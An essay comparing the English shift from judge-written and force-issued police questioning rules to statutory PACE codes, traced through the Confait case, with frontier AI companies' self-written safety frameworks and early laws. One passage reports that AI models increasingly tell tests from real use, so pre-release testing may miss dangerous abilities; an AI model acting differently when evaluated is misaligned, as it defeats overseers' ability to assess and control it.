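# From self-written safety rules to statutory codes: English policing and frontier AI

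## What do police rules and AI safety frameworks have in common?

Police in England and Wales question suspects under codes of practice that the government issues under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE). The first codes took effect in 1986. Before then, officers followed statutes, court decisions, guidance from judges, Home Office instructions and their own forces' orders, and most of the detailed rules on treating suspects in police stations had no legal force. Parliament replaced most of those rules after the Confait case, in which the courts wrongly convicted three youths over a killing in London.

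A small number of companies make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies have largely written their own rules on its gravest risks, in published documents called safety frameworks. In each framework, a company states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do at set levels of danger. A few legislatures have begun to make such documents binding.

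Non-binding guidance covered police questioning in England for 74 years, and statutory codes have covered it for the four decades since. This record bears on what moves lawmakers from guidance to law, how they can draft and enforce a binding code, and how far the answers apply to companies that build AI. The comparison is imperfect because judges, not the police, wrote the Judges' Rules, the best known of the old police rules. "Self-written" does fairly describe force orders and daily practice in police stations.

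### The rules on English policing before 1986

| Layer | Who wrote it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Law |
| Common law | Judges, in deciding cases | Law; a court had to exclude an involuntary confession |
| Judges' Rules | Judges of the King's (later Queen's) Bench, outside any particular case | Not law; a court could exclude a statement that police took in breach |
| Administrative Directions and circulars | The Home Office; the judges approved the Directions | Not law |
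| Force orders | Chief officers, such as the Metropolitan Police Commissioner | Internal instructions, which chief officers enforced |

Statute dealt only patchily with stopping, arresting and detaining people. Some big-city forces still searched people in the street for stolen goods under powers unchanged since the Metropolitan Police Act 1839. An Act of 1952 required the police to bring an arrested person before magistrates "as soon as practicable", which Parliament left undefined. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure's *Report* (1981) and its companion volume on the existing law explain that the task of investigating offences gradually passed from juries to justices of the peace and then, in the nineteenth century, to the police, but no statute ever stated that officers could question a person in custody.

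The common law filled part of the gap by controlling what evidence a court would admit. A confession had to be voluntary, meaning that nobody in authority had obtained it by threat, inducement or oppression. Judges applied this test strictly. In a 1963 case, a confession failed it because the suspect's father had urged him, with a police officer present, to put his cards on the table. The common law also gave everyone the right to refuse to answer police questions.

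In 1882 a judge, Lord Brampton, advised constables to keep their eyes and ears open and their mouths shut, but practice varied between forces. In 1912 the judges drew up the first Judges' Rules at the Home Secretary's request, and in 1964 they issued a new version. Under the 1964 rules, an officer could question anyone, in custody or not, but had to caution them (warn them that they need not say anything) once there was evidence to suspect them of an offence. When the officer had enough evidence to charge a suspect, he had to do so without delay, and then had to stop asking about that offence except in unusual circumstances. Another rule set the form of written statements. The rules did not limit what officers could ask before charge, and officers could keep questioning a suspect who said he would stay silent.

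A breach of the Rules had uncertain consequences. The trial judge could choose to exclude the statement, but the Royal Commission cites a 1972 judgment in which the Court of Appeal held that the outcome ultimately depended on whether the confession was voluntary, "breach or no breach". When the 1964 version appeared, the MP Reginald Paget asked in the House of Commons by what authority judges were legislating. According to Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary, Henry Brooke, replied that this was "not an act of legislation" but an indication of what judges would take into account when they ruled on evidence. He also insisted that the Rules were the judges' responsibility, not his.

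The same exchange is good evidence against calling the Rules self-written. One MP reported that the Police Federation and the chief constables' association were indignant at the lack of consultation. Another complained that the Home Office circular had reached the police on a Saturday, when the Rules applied from the Monday. Brooke answered that the judges had known the views of chief officers and that anyone could have made representations. Even on his account, the police were only commenting on rules that others wrote.

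The Home Office issued its own Administrative Directions with the Rules, covering practical matters such as record-keeping, refreshments and the interviewing of children. Roy Jenkins, then Home Secretary, confirmed in a written answer in Hansard (1976) that his department had drawn up the Directions with the judges' approval. Separate circulars advised chief officers on matters such as fingerprints and the use of cells for juveniles. Jenkins's successor, Merlyn Rees, said in Hansard (1978) that circulars "do not have the force of law".

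The police did write their own force orders. In London, the Commissioner issued them under section 5 of the Metropolitan Police Act 1829, with the Home Secretary's approval, and they filled a large manual. A partial copy from the 1970s, made public through the Undercover Policing Inquiry (Metropolitan Police, 2023), is marked "for police use only". Its subjects include promotion, police dogs, prisoners, courts and traffic. One order required officers who saw anyone in London Fire Brigade uniform canvassing for Christmas tips to take names and addresses and report them to the Brigade. The manual also reproduced the Judges' Rules in full.

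Outsiders could not read that book. Jenkins refused to place the orders in the parliamentary library, telling MPs that they were confidential to the police service (Hansard, 1976). A minister later said they contained guidance on operational and other matters that it was not in the public interest to release (Hansard, 1981). The Commissioner did not agree to release an edited version until the end of 1982 (Hansard, 1982). AI companies, by contrast, publish their safety frameworks.

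Supervision was also largely internal. Hansard (1978) records Rees telling MPs that enforcing force orders on the Rules and Directions was a matter for chief officers. Jenkins had earlier declined to ask chief constables to report on how they ensured that officers applied the Rules. Instead, he asked the Inspectors of Constabulary, who visited forces on the Home Secretary's behalf, to pay particular attention to the subject. But the inspectors did not cover the Metropolitan Police, the largest force in the country.

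The right to see a solicitor shows how well or badly the layers worked together. No statute gave a suspect that right. The introduction to the Judges' Rules stated the principle that everyone should be able to consult a solicitor privately, provided this caused no "unreasonable delay or hindrance" to the investigation. An Administrative Direction applied a different test, allowing a telephone call to a solicitor if no hindrance was "reasonably likely". In 1977 Parliament entitled people in custody to have one person told of their arrest, again with an exception for the needs of the investigation. Under all three texts, the police decided whether the exception applied.

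The police came closest to making their own rules when they used that discretion. In 1929 an earlier royal commission found that the great majority of forces avoided questioning people in custody. By 1981 such questioning had become ordinary practice without a decision by Parliament. Governments had also kept the subject out of wider reviews, with ministers advising the royal commission on the police that reported in 1962 to leave interrogation to the judges. When the Royal Commission collected the rules in 1981, it described them as "jigsaw pieces of two centuries of police and legal history".

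### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to a response if the model has it. In May 2025, one such ability in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was significantly helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model could do this, Anthropic committed to stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model that month under those protections because it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

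Other companies did much the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. So thresholds have affected how companies release models. But the company picks the threshold, judges the results and can rewrite the document. The tests are also getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

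AI safety frameworks became more common through a voluntary pledge. A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had frameworks when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea held a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and no government gained the power to penalise a company for breaking its commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but this count does not measure whether companies have followed their frameworks.

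### From pledge to state-set rules

Three steps separate a voluntary promise from full regulation, and much of the argument about AI law is over which of them to take.

The first is a pledge, where the company writes the text and answers for it only to its own board, its customers and the public. The Seoul commitments are a pledge, though companies made them in front of governments.

The next step is a law that requires a company to have, publish and follow its own safety framework, and allows a public authority to act against a company that does not. California enacted a law of this form in September 2025. The company still decides what counts as dangerous and what it will do about it, within any limits the law sets, so a cautious company may end up with heavier duties than a careless one.

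At the last step, a public body writes or approves the rules, and a company cannot loosen them by editing a document. Statutory codes, such as the PACE codes, are one way to do this. They are detailed rules issued under an Act of a legislature. The Act sets out who makes the rules, how they are approved and what follows from a breach.

The old police rules do not fit neatly on this staircase, because it ties who writes a rule to what makes it binding, and the two can vary independently. Judges wrote the Judges' Rules, which had weak legal force, while police forces wrote their own orders and relied on their chain of command to enforce them. When Parliament acted, it replaced the judges' guidance with state-set codes rather than turning the Commissioner's orders into promises that a court could enforce. English policing therefore offers many lessons about the move to state-set rules but very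 few about the middle step, where most of the first AI laws have landed.

### The usual comparisons

People don't usually compare AI with policing. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compare AI with the three regulatory regimes that come up most in British policy discussion: medicines, financial services and carbon emissions reduction. They grant that none fits AI exactly, but point to shared features, including a few powerful companies, fast-moving products and systems that outsiders find hard to inspect. They conclude that voluntary schemes are "no substitute for robust public oversight" by regulators with real enforcement powers. They also observe that British regulatory regimes developed gradually in response to mounting harm, and argue that a government need not wait for AI to cause similar harm before regulating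 it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks instead at six arrangements, including American regulation of medical devices, international inspection of nuclear sites and the voluntary commitments of AI companies, which he classes as self-governance. He includes the companies' commitments because he considers them "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. His ratings are one analyst's judgments, and he acknowledges that they don't show whether oversight is weak at the frontier because the models are hard for people to assess or simply because the companies designed their commitments to be voluntary.

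The police record helps a little with that ambiguity. A constable in 1970 was no harder to understand than the judges who guided him or the officials who wrote his circulars. If non-binding rules failed to restrain him, the main reason cannot be that he was hard to understand, and the design of the rules becomes a much more likely cause.

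## Why did the Judges' Rules fail to protect suspects?

The Judges' Rules grew out of a disagreement between judges about the caution. In 1906 one judge censured a Birmingham police officer for cautioning a prisoner, and another judge on the same circuit censured an officer for not doing so. The chief constable asked for advice from the Lord Chief Justice, who replied that a constable who had decided to charge someone should caution them before taking a statement. The judges approved four rules in 1912 and five more in 1918, and all nine stayed in force until 1964.

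### What the Rules required

Under the early Rules, an officer had to caution someone once he had "made up his mind" to charge them, which only he could know. He also had to caution anyone in custody before questioning them. Under the 1964 version, the duty depended on the evidence instead of the officer's intentions, but "evidence" meant information that a court could admit. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure took this to mean that an officer could have enough suspicion to arrest someone and still have no duty to caution them. It found that, in practice, the police cautioned people once they had that much suspicion.

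Under the 1964 Rules, an officer questioning a suspect after caution had to note when and where the questioning began and ended and who was there, but not what anyone said. He had to keep a full, signed record of questions and answers only for the few questions he could put after charge. If a suspect chose to make a written statement and an officer wrote it for him, the officer had to take down the suspect's exact words and invite him to correct and sign them.

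The Administrative Directions added some protection for people who might struggle in an interview. "As far as practicable", officers were to question anyone under 17 only with a parent or guardian present or, failing that, another adult of the same sex who was not a police officer. Under another Direction, officers were to tell people in custody their rights orally as well as putting up notices. Neither the Rules nor the Directions entitled a solicitor to sit in on the questioning. Until 1976, the Home Office had no specific guidance on interviewing suspects with a "mental handicap", the term used at the time.

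### The Confait case

At 1.21 am on Saturday 22 April 1972, the London Fire Brigade received a call to a burning house, according to Gillman's (1981) magazine article *Beyond reasonable doubt?*. The body of Maxwell Confait, who had been murdered, was inside the house, at 27 Doggett Road in Lewisham, south-east London. Within days the police arrested three youths, Colin Lattimore, Ronald Leighton and Ahmet Salih. Officers questioned them without their parents present and obtained oral and written admissions covering both the fire and the killing.

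The police surgeon and the pathologist first put the time of death between 8 pm and 10 pm, when all three youths had alibis, as the magazine The Justice Gap recounts. At the trial, both appeared to change their minds and allowed that Confait could have died as late as 1 am, when none of the three had an alibi.

On 24 November 1972 the court convicted Leighton of murder, Lattimore of manslaughter on the grounds of diminished responsibility, and all three of arson. Salih did not stand trial for the killing. Christopher Price, the MP for Lewisham West, led a campaign on their behalf. In 1975 the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, sent the case to the Court of Appeal, which quashed all the convictions on 17 October.

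The government then asked Sir Henry Fisher, a former High Court judge, to establish how the case had come to trial. He heard evidence in private, and his remit did not cover the trial. He delivered his *Report of an inquiry into the death of Maxwell Confait* (1977) after nearly two years. Merlyn Rees, who had succeeded Jenkins, summarised it in a written answer in Hansard (1977). Fisher criticised the police for interviewing the youths without their parents and for specific breaches of the Judges' Rules. He also criticised the pathologist, the office of the Director of Public Prosecutions and the prosecuting counsel. But he rejected the allegation that officers had assaulted the youths.

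Fisher also found widespread ignorance of the Rules. In a debate (Hansard, 1978), Price said the "most shattering" finding was that nobody, including eminent barristers and judges, understood what the Rules meant. That probably overstated the finding a little, because Price had said earlier in the speech that Fisher referred openly to ignorance among the police but only implied it among the barristers and the trial judge.

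The most disputed part of the report was about who had committed the killing and the arson. Fisher accepted that Lattimore had been at a youth club until about 11.30 pm and, since Confait had probably died before 10.30 pm, that Lattimore had no part in the killing. So at least one confession was false. Yet Fisher concluded that all three had probably taken part in the arson and that Leighton and Salih had probably been involved in the killing. He was deciding what was more likely than not, a lower standard than a criminal court's, and his view did not restore the convictions. Price thought Fisher's view "wildly wrong" and objected in particular to the theory that Lattimore's false confession came more from his two friends than from the police.

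Later evidence vindicated Price. The Director of Public Prosecutions received new information in January 1980, and in August the Attorney General gave his conclusions in a written answer, printed in Hansard (1980). He was satisfied that Confait had died before midday on Friday 21 April, more than twelve hours before the fire. He was also satisfied that if Fisher had had this evidence, he would not have found any of the three responsible for the death or the arson. The Attorney General did not use the word "innocent", but his conclusions left no case against them. He added that there was not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else.

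Like the jury, Fisher was wrong about the confessions. He had a great deal of evidence that the courts had never seen, and he knew that the police had broken the Rules, but he still believed most of what the youths had confessed to. The interviews had not been recorded, so he had to reconstruct years later how three frightened teenagers had come to make those statements.

### Questioning in ordinary cases

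A single murder case can't show how the police usually behaved, and Fisher warned against drawing general conclusions from it. The Royal Commission, which the government set up in 1978, gathered research that provides better evidence.

The most favourable findings came from the Home Office's own research unit. For *Police Interrogation* (Softley, 1980), observers followed 218 suspects through four police stations between February and May 1979. They found that officers generally kept to the spirit of the Rules, though not always to the letter. However, the officers knew they were being observed, and the sample included no exceptionally serious offences, so the study provides little evidence of how detectives handled murder cases.

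Four in five first interviews at the station took less than half an hour, and one in twenty took more than 45 minutes. About six in ten suspects confessed or made some admission. Only 4% refused to answer any questions of substance, and another 8% refused some. Barrie Irving, who studied interrogation at a single station for the Royal Commission, thought that staying silent in a police interview room took "an abnormal exercise of will". Very few suspects, therefore, could bring themselves to use the right described in the caution.

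Access to a solicitor is harder to measure because the results depend heavily on whom researchers studied. The Royal Commission compared Softley's observations with two earlier studies: Baldwin and McConville's interviews with defendants who pleaded not guilty at Birmingham Crown Court, and Michael Zander's study of convicted prisoners.

| People studied | Share who asked for a solicitor | Share of those requests that police refused |
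|---|---|---|
| Suspects under observation at four stations, 1979 | About one in ten | A third |
| Defendants pleading not guilty in Birmingham, published 1979 | A third | More than three-quarters |
| Convicted prisoners, published 1972 | Rather less than half | Three-quarters |

The Royal Commission advised some caution about the two studies that relied on defendants' own accounts, because convicted prisoners have reasons to complain about the police. But the gap could exist even if the defendants were telling the truth. Crown Court cases are more serious than the average arrest, and officers may well have refused more often when they had more to lose. Softley's refusal rate also rests on very few people, roughly seven given the sample size.

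In all three studies, most suspects never asked for a solicitor. Many may not have known that they could. In one force in Softley's study, where officers told suspects about the right, one in five asked, compared with one in fifteen elsewhere. Few forces took adequate steps to tell suspects, and most relied on a notice in the charge office and cell block. Fisher had warned that the Direction on these rights could become "a dead letter", a phrase Price quoted to the Home Secretary (Hansard, 1978).

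Young suspects fared somewhat better, as officers generally found an adult to sit with them. But Softley's study of 50 juveniles found that a third of the parents were unavailable or refused to come. The delay exceeded three hours in about one case in five. When no parent was on the way, officers had a strong reason to decide that waiting was not "practicable".

### Separating the causes

**Vague wording** did the most harm when it came to how hard an officer could press a suspect. A confession obtained by "oppression" was inadmissible, and the courts defined oppression as something that saps a suspect's free will. Whether questioning was oppressive depended on its length, the breaks, the refreshments and the suspect's character, so an interview could be oppressive for a child but lawful for a hardened criminal. The officer had to guess at the suspect's state of mind, and so did the judge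 months later.

The law on inducements was no easier to follow. In one case, two boys' confessions remained admissible after a mother urged them, "as good boys", to tell the truth. In another, the court threw out a juvenile's confession after a social worker told the juvenile that honesty was always the best policy. Irving complained that nobody questioning a suspect could know when he was breaking such a rule. His research also suggested that the legal test missed the main danger, because custody itself could break many people's resolve, but ordinary custody did not make a confession involuntary in law.

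The Direction to tell people in custody about their rights was plain, but most forces did not follow it properly, so clearer wording would not have been enough to protect suspects.

**Obscurity** was a real problem, but the government could fix much of it easily. The Rules and Directions were already on sale as a pamphlet, as Rees pointed out in Hansard (1978). The later circulars that changed or explained them were harder to find, and many were missing from *Archbold*, the manual judges used in court. Fisher also repeatedly cited the Metropolitan Police's confidential orders. Price, who had asked unsuccessfully for these to be published, called them "secret rules".

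In June 1978 the Home Office reissued the Rules, Directions and related circulars as a single document (Hansard, 1978). Softley's observers began work in February 1979 and still found officers refusing a third of requests for a solicitor. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the reissue, so it is unclear whether the new document helped, but it did not solve the problem.

**The lack of a record** made breaches hard to prove. Officers rarely took full verbatim notes. They usually wrote up the interview afterwards, and the suspect learned only later what they had written. In court, officers tended to present these notes as word-for-word accounts. If two officers had been present, their notebooks usually matched exactly, which could impress a jury or make it suspicious. Much questioning also happened away from the station. In a Cranfield Institute of Technology study of nearly 1,200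 suspects, half had answered at least some questions elsewhere.

Julie Vennard's study of contested trials in magistrates' courts found that when defendants challenged evidence of oral statements, they nearly always disputed its accuracy. They challenged the accuracy of fewer than one in ten written statements, but the voluntariness of nearly 40%. A signature was good evidence of what a suspect had said but did little to show whether he had said it voluntarily. A tape of the whole interview could have helped establish both, but in April 1978 the government had still not decided whether even to run an experiment. Price suspected that the obstacle was police opposition rather than cost.

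**The Rules had no dependable sanction**, so an officer might face no consequences even for a proven breach. Judges could decide whether to exclude a confession obtained in breach of the Rules, but the question came up only at contested trials. About one in five people the police arrested were never prosecuted, and most of those prosecuted pleaded guilty.

In *R v Sang* (1979), the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that disciplining the police was, in Lord Diplock's words, "no part of a judge's function". The judge's concern was how the prosecution used evidence at the trial. Some earlier judgments had suggested that a court could reject evidence because the police had behaved badly in getting it. After *Sang*, judges could still exclude confessions, which was the existing sanction for breaking the Rules, but they could not do so simply to punish the police.

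Lord Diplock pointed to the civil courts and police discipline instead. Civil claims were expensive and hard to prove, and police funds paid the costs if the claimant won. Breaking force orders, which contained the Rules, could in principle be a disciplinary offence. In July 1976 Lord Gardiner asked how many officers had faced charges for breaking the Rules in the previous five years. Hansard records that the government could not tell him, because forces brought charges under the general discipline code whether or not the conduct also broke the Rules. Forces may have punished some officers, but ministers had no figures to check whether the threat of discipline was working.

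Price wanted courts to automatically reject any evidence that the police had obtained in breach of the Rules. He argued that breaches would continue as long as judges could overlook them. Better records would have helped judges and senior officers see what had happened in the interview room, but would not have obliged them to act.

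## What turned a wrongful conviction into legislation?

The Court of Appeal cleared the three youths in the Confait case in October 1975. Just over ten years later, in January 1986, statutory codes replaced the Judges' Rules. The Act that Parliament passed near the end of that period extended police powers as well as protecting suspects.

### Ten years from judgment to codes

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
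|---|---|---|
| From the appeal judgment to the announcement of a royal commission | October 1975 to June 1977 | 20 months |
| Royal Commission's appointment, research and report | June 1977 to January 1981 | 43 months |
| Consultation and drafting | January 1981 to November 1982 | 22 months |
| First Bill, lost at the 1983 election | November 1982 to May 1983 | 6 months |
| Revision | May to October 1983 | 5 months |
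| Second Bill | October 1983 to October 1984 | 12 months |
| Preparation for the Act and codes | October 1984 to January 1986 | 14 months |

The government announced Fisher's inquiry within weeks of the appeal judgment. According to Hansard, Christopher Price, the MP who had campaigned for the youths, later told the Commons that the Home Office had received Fisher's report privately in March 1977 but had not published it until December. He said that one of Fisher's first recommendations was a royal commission. So the Home Office already had that recommendation when the government announced the Royal Commission in June.

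Like Fisher, Michael Zander, a legal academic at the London School of Economics (LSE), wanted a major inquiry. He argued in the *Criminal Law Review* in May 1977 that the criminal process was ripe for one. *Michael Zander KC*, his LSE staff profile, says that he had sent an advance copy of the article to the Home Secretary's political adviser and met him on 4 April, and that the article led to the announcement a month after it came out. The article probably helped, but Fisher's recommendation had reached the Home Office shortly before, so it is hard to tell how much difference the article made on its own.

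The Royal Commission accounted for more than a third of the ten years. The government took seven months to appoint it. When the members started work in February 1978, they found so little research on their subject that they commissioned their own. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure reports that it held 50 full meetings, received 447 written submissions, visited every police force in England and Wales, and cost nearly £1.2 million in total. Price had feared that the Home Office would use the Commission to bury Fisher's proposals, but the Commission's research strengthened the case for them by finding similar failings in ordinary cases.

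William Whitelaw, Home Secretary in the Conservative government that took office in 1979, sent out a consultation paper in August 1981. Hansard's *Criminal Procedure (Philips Report)* (1981) records MPs' debate on the report that November. By June 1982 Whitelaw was preparing draft codes of practice, according to his written answer in Hansard (1982), and he presented the Police and Criminal Evidence Bill that November.

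The Bill was still before Parliament when Margaret Thatcher called an election for June 1983. In the few days left, the government could in practice pass only Bills that the opposition parties would let through. John Biffen, the Leader of the House, told MPs that co-operation on this one "was not forthcoming" (Hansard, 1983). The Conservatives won the election, and a new Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, presented a revised Bill that October. It became law on 31 October 1984.

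Most of the Act did not take effect for another fourteen months. Ed Cape, a law professor, told the journalist Catherine Baksi in an interview for the Act's fortieth anniversary that the delay allowed time for training, new procedures and the codes. Turner and Corteen's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a textbook entry, instead attributes a year's delay to the miners' strike. The strike did occupy many officers, but it ended in March 1985, ten months before the main provisions took effect. Preparing 43 forces for a new system probably explains much of the delay.

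### Powers in exchange for safeguards

An earlier attempt to change the rules in the prosecution's favour had failed. In 1972 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that advised the Home Secretary, proposed that if a suspect stayed silent about a fact with the police and then relied on it at trial, the jury could infer that it was untrue. The committee argued that crime was increasing and that the public wanted the law to be "less tender to criminals".

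Many lawyers and politicians were appalled, because they saw the right of silence as part of a free citizen's relationship with the state. Others would have accepted the change if the police had to tape-record interviews. According to the Royal Commission, opposition from these two groups together led the government to drop the proposal.

When James Callaghan, the Labour Prime Minister, announced the Royal Commission, he gave both camps a reason to support it. In his statement, printed in Hansard (1977), he cited continuing pressure for safeguards and a continuing rise in crime, but did not mention the Confait case. He asked for a review of the whole criminal process that kept in mind the "fundamental balance" between the community's interest and the individual's rights.

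The phrase settled very little. The Royal Commission itself doubted whether anyone could weigh one person's rights against the interests of a whole society, and it refused to assume that the right answer lay halfway between the two camps. In the 1981 debate, the Opposition's spokesman complained that the concept was "of such universal application as to be meaningless", since everyone wanted a balance and disagreed only about where to strike it. But the vagueness was politically useful, because a chief constable and a civil liberties lawyer could both support the review without agreeing on what it should recommend.

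The police wanted powers that only Parliament could give them. In written evidence titled *The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure*, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner asked for more powers to stop, search and detain people. Some of the gaps in the law were hard to defend. Whitelaw told MPs that the police could not get a warrant to search a house for a murder victim's body. A constable in England and Wales also could not stop and search someone he suspected of carrying an offensive weapon in public, although constables in Scotland could. Powers of arrest were scattered across about 70 Acts, and the time limit on detention was vague.

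Critics of the police wanted rights that were harder for officers to override. In the second-reading debate of November 1982, recorded in Hansard's *Police and Criminal Evidence Bill*, Whitelaw presented the two sets of demands as parts of one scheme.

| Subject | What the police gained | What suspects gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | A national power to search for stolen goods and offensive weapons | A requirement that officers have reasonable suspicion, explain the search and record it where practicable |
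| Detention without charge | Authority to hold people for up to 96 hours in serious cases | A 24-hour limit in other cases, and control by magistrates over the longest periods |
| Legal advice | A power to delay access in limited circumstances | A right to a solicitor, in statute for the first time |
| Fingerprints | Compulsory fingerprinting from the age of 10 instead of 14 | Written criteria and authorisation by a senior officer |

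Whitelaw was careful to keep the package together. In February 1981 an MP asked him to commit to tape-recording interviews, given its wide support. He replied that he could not promise to "pluck one part out of the report" (Hansard, 1981). If he had enacted the popular safeguards early, he would have had less to offer in return for the more contentious powers.

Two of the Royal Commission's sixteen members disliked the terms of the exchange. They argued that officers who exceeded their powers should be restrained, and that Parliament should not legalise the excess and merely ask for better records. They also wanted courts to exclude improperly obtained confessions automatically. The majority replied that undefined powers left more room for abuse than defined ones, and that excluding evidence could affect only a tiny proportion of police work.

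The terms kept changing as the Bills went through Parliament. Between the two Bills, Home Office ministers spoke with the Law Society, the British Medical Association, newspaper editors and the National Council for Civil Liberties, as well as police bodies, according to an answer in Hansard (1983). The revised Bill included an explicit commitment to tape recording, limited intimate body searches to protective purposes and created a stronger complaints authority. A Commons committee then examined it in 59 sittings, then a record.

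Hansard's *Police and Criminal Evidence Bill* shows how far apart the parties remained at the third reading in 1984. Brittan called the Bill "both a law and order and a civil liberties measure". Gerald Kaufman, for Labour, claimed the credit for almost every improvement but still thought the Bill "profoundly obnoxious". He calculated from London figures that the police might stop and search up to 7 million people a year. Police officers had also won a guarantee that they could not lose their job or rank at a disciplinary hearing without being offered legal representation.

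Kaufman accused ministers of repeatedly overriding the Royal Commission. They had, but some of the changes helped suspects. The Commission would have let the police arrest people for any imprisonable offence, set no upper limit on detention and let courts admit all confessions except those obtained by extreme methods such as violence. The government rejected all three recommendations. But it let superintendents authorise road checks, a decision the Commission had wanted assistant chief constables to make.

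Losing the first Bill therefore delayed the safeguards, probably by about a year, but it also gave critics time to improve them.

### Scandal, crime and the Brixton riots

Riots broke out in Brixton, in south London, in April 1981 after an intensive stop-and-search operation. Lord Scarman, the judge who investigated them, published his report that November. Some writers give his report a larger part in the history of the Act than the dates allow. Turner and Corteen list his conclusions among the causes of the Royal Commission, which had reported ten months before he did. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Riots in England* says that Scarman's report led to major changes in the law through the Act. But *Stop and Search*, a chapter on the history of the power, says that Scarman proposed no changes to stop-and-search powers, and that public concern and campaigners did more to bring about regulation.

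Ministers' statements suggest that Scarman played a supporting role. Patrick Mayhew, a Home Office minister, told MPs in January 1982 that Scarman agreed with what the Royal Commission had already recommended on stop and search (Hansard, 1982). That endorsement was valuable to the government. When an MP asked for evidence that the new search powers would reduce crime, Whitelaw cited Scarman and the Commission and said the powers had "a very good parentage". Scarman also made a proposal of his own, a duty to consult local people about policing, which the government put into the Bill.

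The politics of crime had much more influence. By the Royal Commission's figures, recorded indictable offences, broadly the more serious crimes, had risen from about 500,000 in 1950 to 2.4 million in 1978. Whitelaw opened the second-reading debate by calling the Bill a major step towards more effective law enforcement. The Conservative Party's *Police and Criminal Evidence Bill* (1982), a briefing for its supporters, presented the legislation as part of the party's commitment to law and order.

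Neither rising crime nor the Confait scandal alone would probably have led to legislation. The 1972 proposals responded to rising crime but offered suspects little in return, and they failed. In 1978 the Home Office responded to Fisher's criticisms without waiting for the Royal Commission, but it only reissued the existing rules in one document. The Confait case made police questioning a subject for reform and gave critics their best evidence. Concern about crime gave a Conservative government a reason to spend two years of parliamentary time on a subject that its Labour predecessor had sent for review.

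The better-known wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six did not cause the Act. Courts convicted all ten people in 1975 over IRA pub bombings. The Court of Appeal quashed the Guildford convictions in October 1989 and the Birmingham ones in March 1991, years after PACE took effect. Baksi gets the order right but suggests that emerging evidence of police misconduct in both cases helped to shape the reform. Campaigners already had doubts by 1984, but the Court of Appeal still upheld the Birmingham convictions in January 1988. The Royal Commission's account of its origins names the Confait case and neither of the others. The Guildford and Birmingham cases influenced a later Act, through a different royal commission.

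### Other failures, other outcomes

In 1974 the government asked a committee under Lord Devlin, a retired judge, to examine identification evidence. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified two men, Luke Dougherty and Laszlo Virag, and courts had convicted both. Devlin's April 1976 report proposed a statute that would normally prevent juries from convicting on eyewitness identification alone.

Within three months, the Court of Appeal told trial judges in *R v Turnbull* to warn juries that honest witnesses can be mistaken, and to stop a case that depended on poor, unsupported identification evidence. This was weaker than Devlin's rule, because a good sighting could still be enough to convict. The Home Office then advised forces on identity parades in a 1978 circular. The Royal Commission decided not to examine identification again in detail because it was already under separate review. Identification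 procedures eventually got a statutory code, but only because Parliament was already legislating on police powers.

A defendant may never learn of evidence in his favour if the police or prosecutors withhold it. In 1981 the Royal Commission recommended that prosecutors in Crown Court cases have a duty to give the defence any document with some bearing on the charges, except sensitive material. The Attorney General issued guidelines instead.

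In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed Judith Ward's convictions for IRA bombings, including an attack on a coach that killed 12 people. She had spent 18 years in custody. The court found that the prosecution and government scientists had failed to disclose evidence that could have helped her, and it insisted on a broad duty of disclosure.

A royal commission under Lord Runciman was already at work. The government had announced it in March 1991, on the day the Birmingham Six went free. Police and prosecutors complained that the courts' new demands were unmanageable, and the commission largely agreed in its 1993 report. It proposed a narrower duty on the prosecution and a new requirement for defendants to outline their defence before trial. Zander, a member of the commission, dissented from the second proposal.

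The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 adopted both ideas. Under its code, which took effect in 1997, investigators must record and keep relevant material and tell the prosecutor about it. The defence benefited from this statutory duty to keep records, while the Act freed the police and prosecutors from the wider duty that judges had imposed. The scandal had led the courts to strengthen a protection, which Parliament then partly reversed.

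The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007 to set quality standards for the laboratories and police units that analyse evidence. The regulator published a code in 2011 but had no legal power to enforce it. Ministers accepted that the post needed statutory powers, but for years they did not introduce a Bill themselves.

In 2017 the police disclosed that staff at a Manchester laboratory might have manipulated toxicology results, and forces had to review about 10,000 cases. The law still did not change until a Labour backbencher, Darren Jones, introduced a private member's Bill with government support. It became the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, which requires the regulator to write a code that the Home Secretary and both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Act also allows the regulator to investigate failures and stop unsafe work. The first statutory code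 took effect in October 2023, twelve years after the voluntary one. One benefit of the long voluntary trial was that the regulator could build on standards that many laboratories already followed.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

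The police could meet the court's main objection with clearer policies, and the court did not say they needed a new Act before they could use the technology. Forces therefore rewrote their policies, and the College of Policing, their professional body, issued national guidance in 2022. The Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework in December 2025, more than five years after the judgment.

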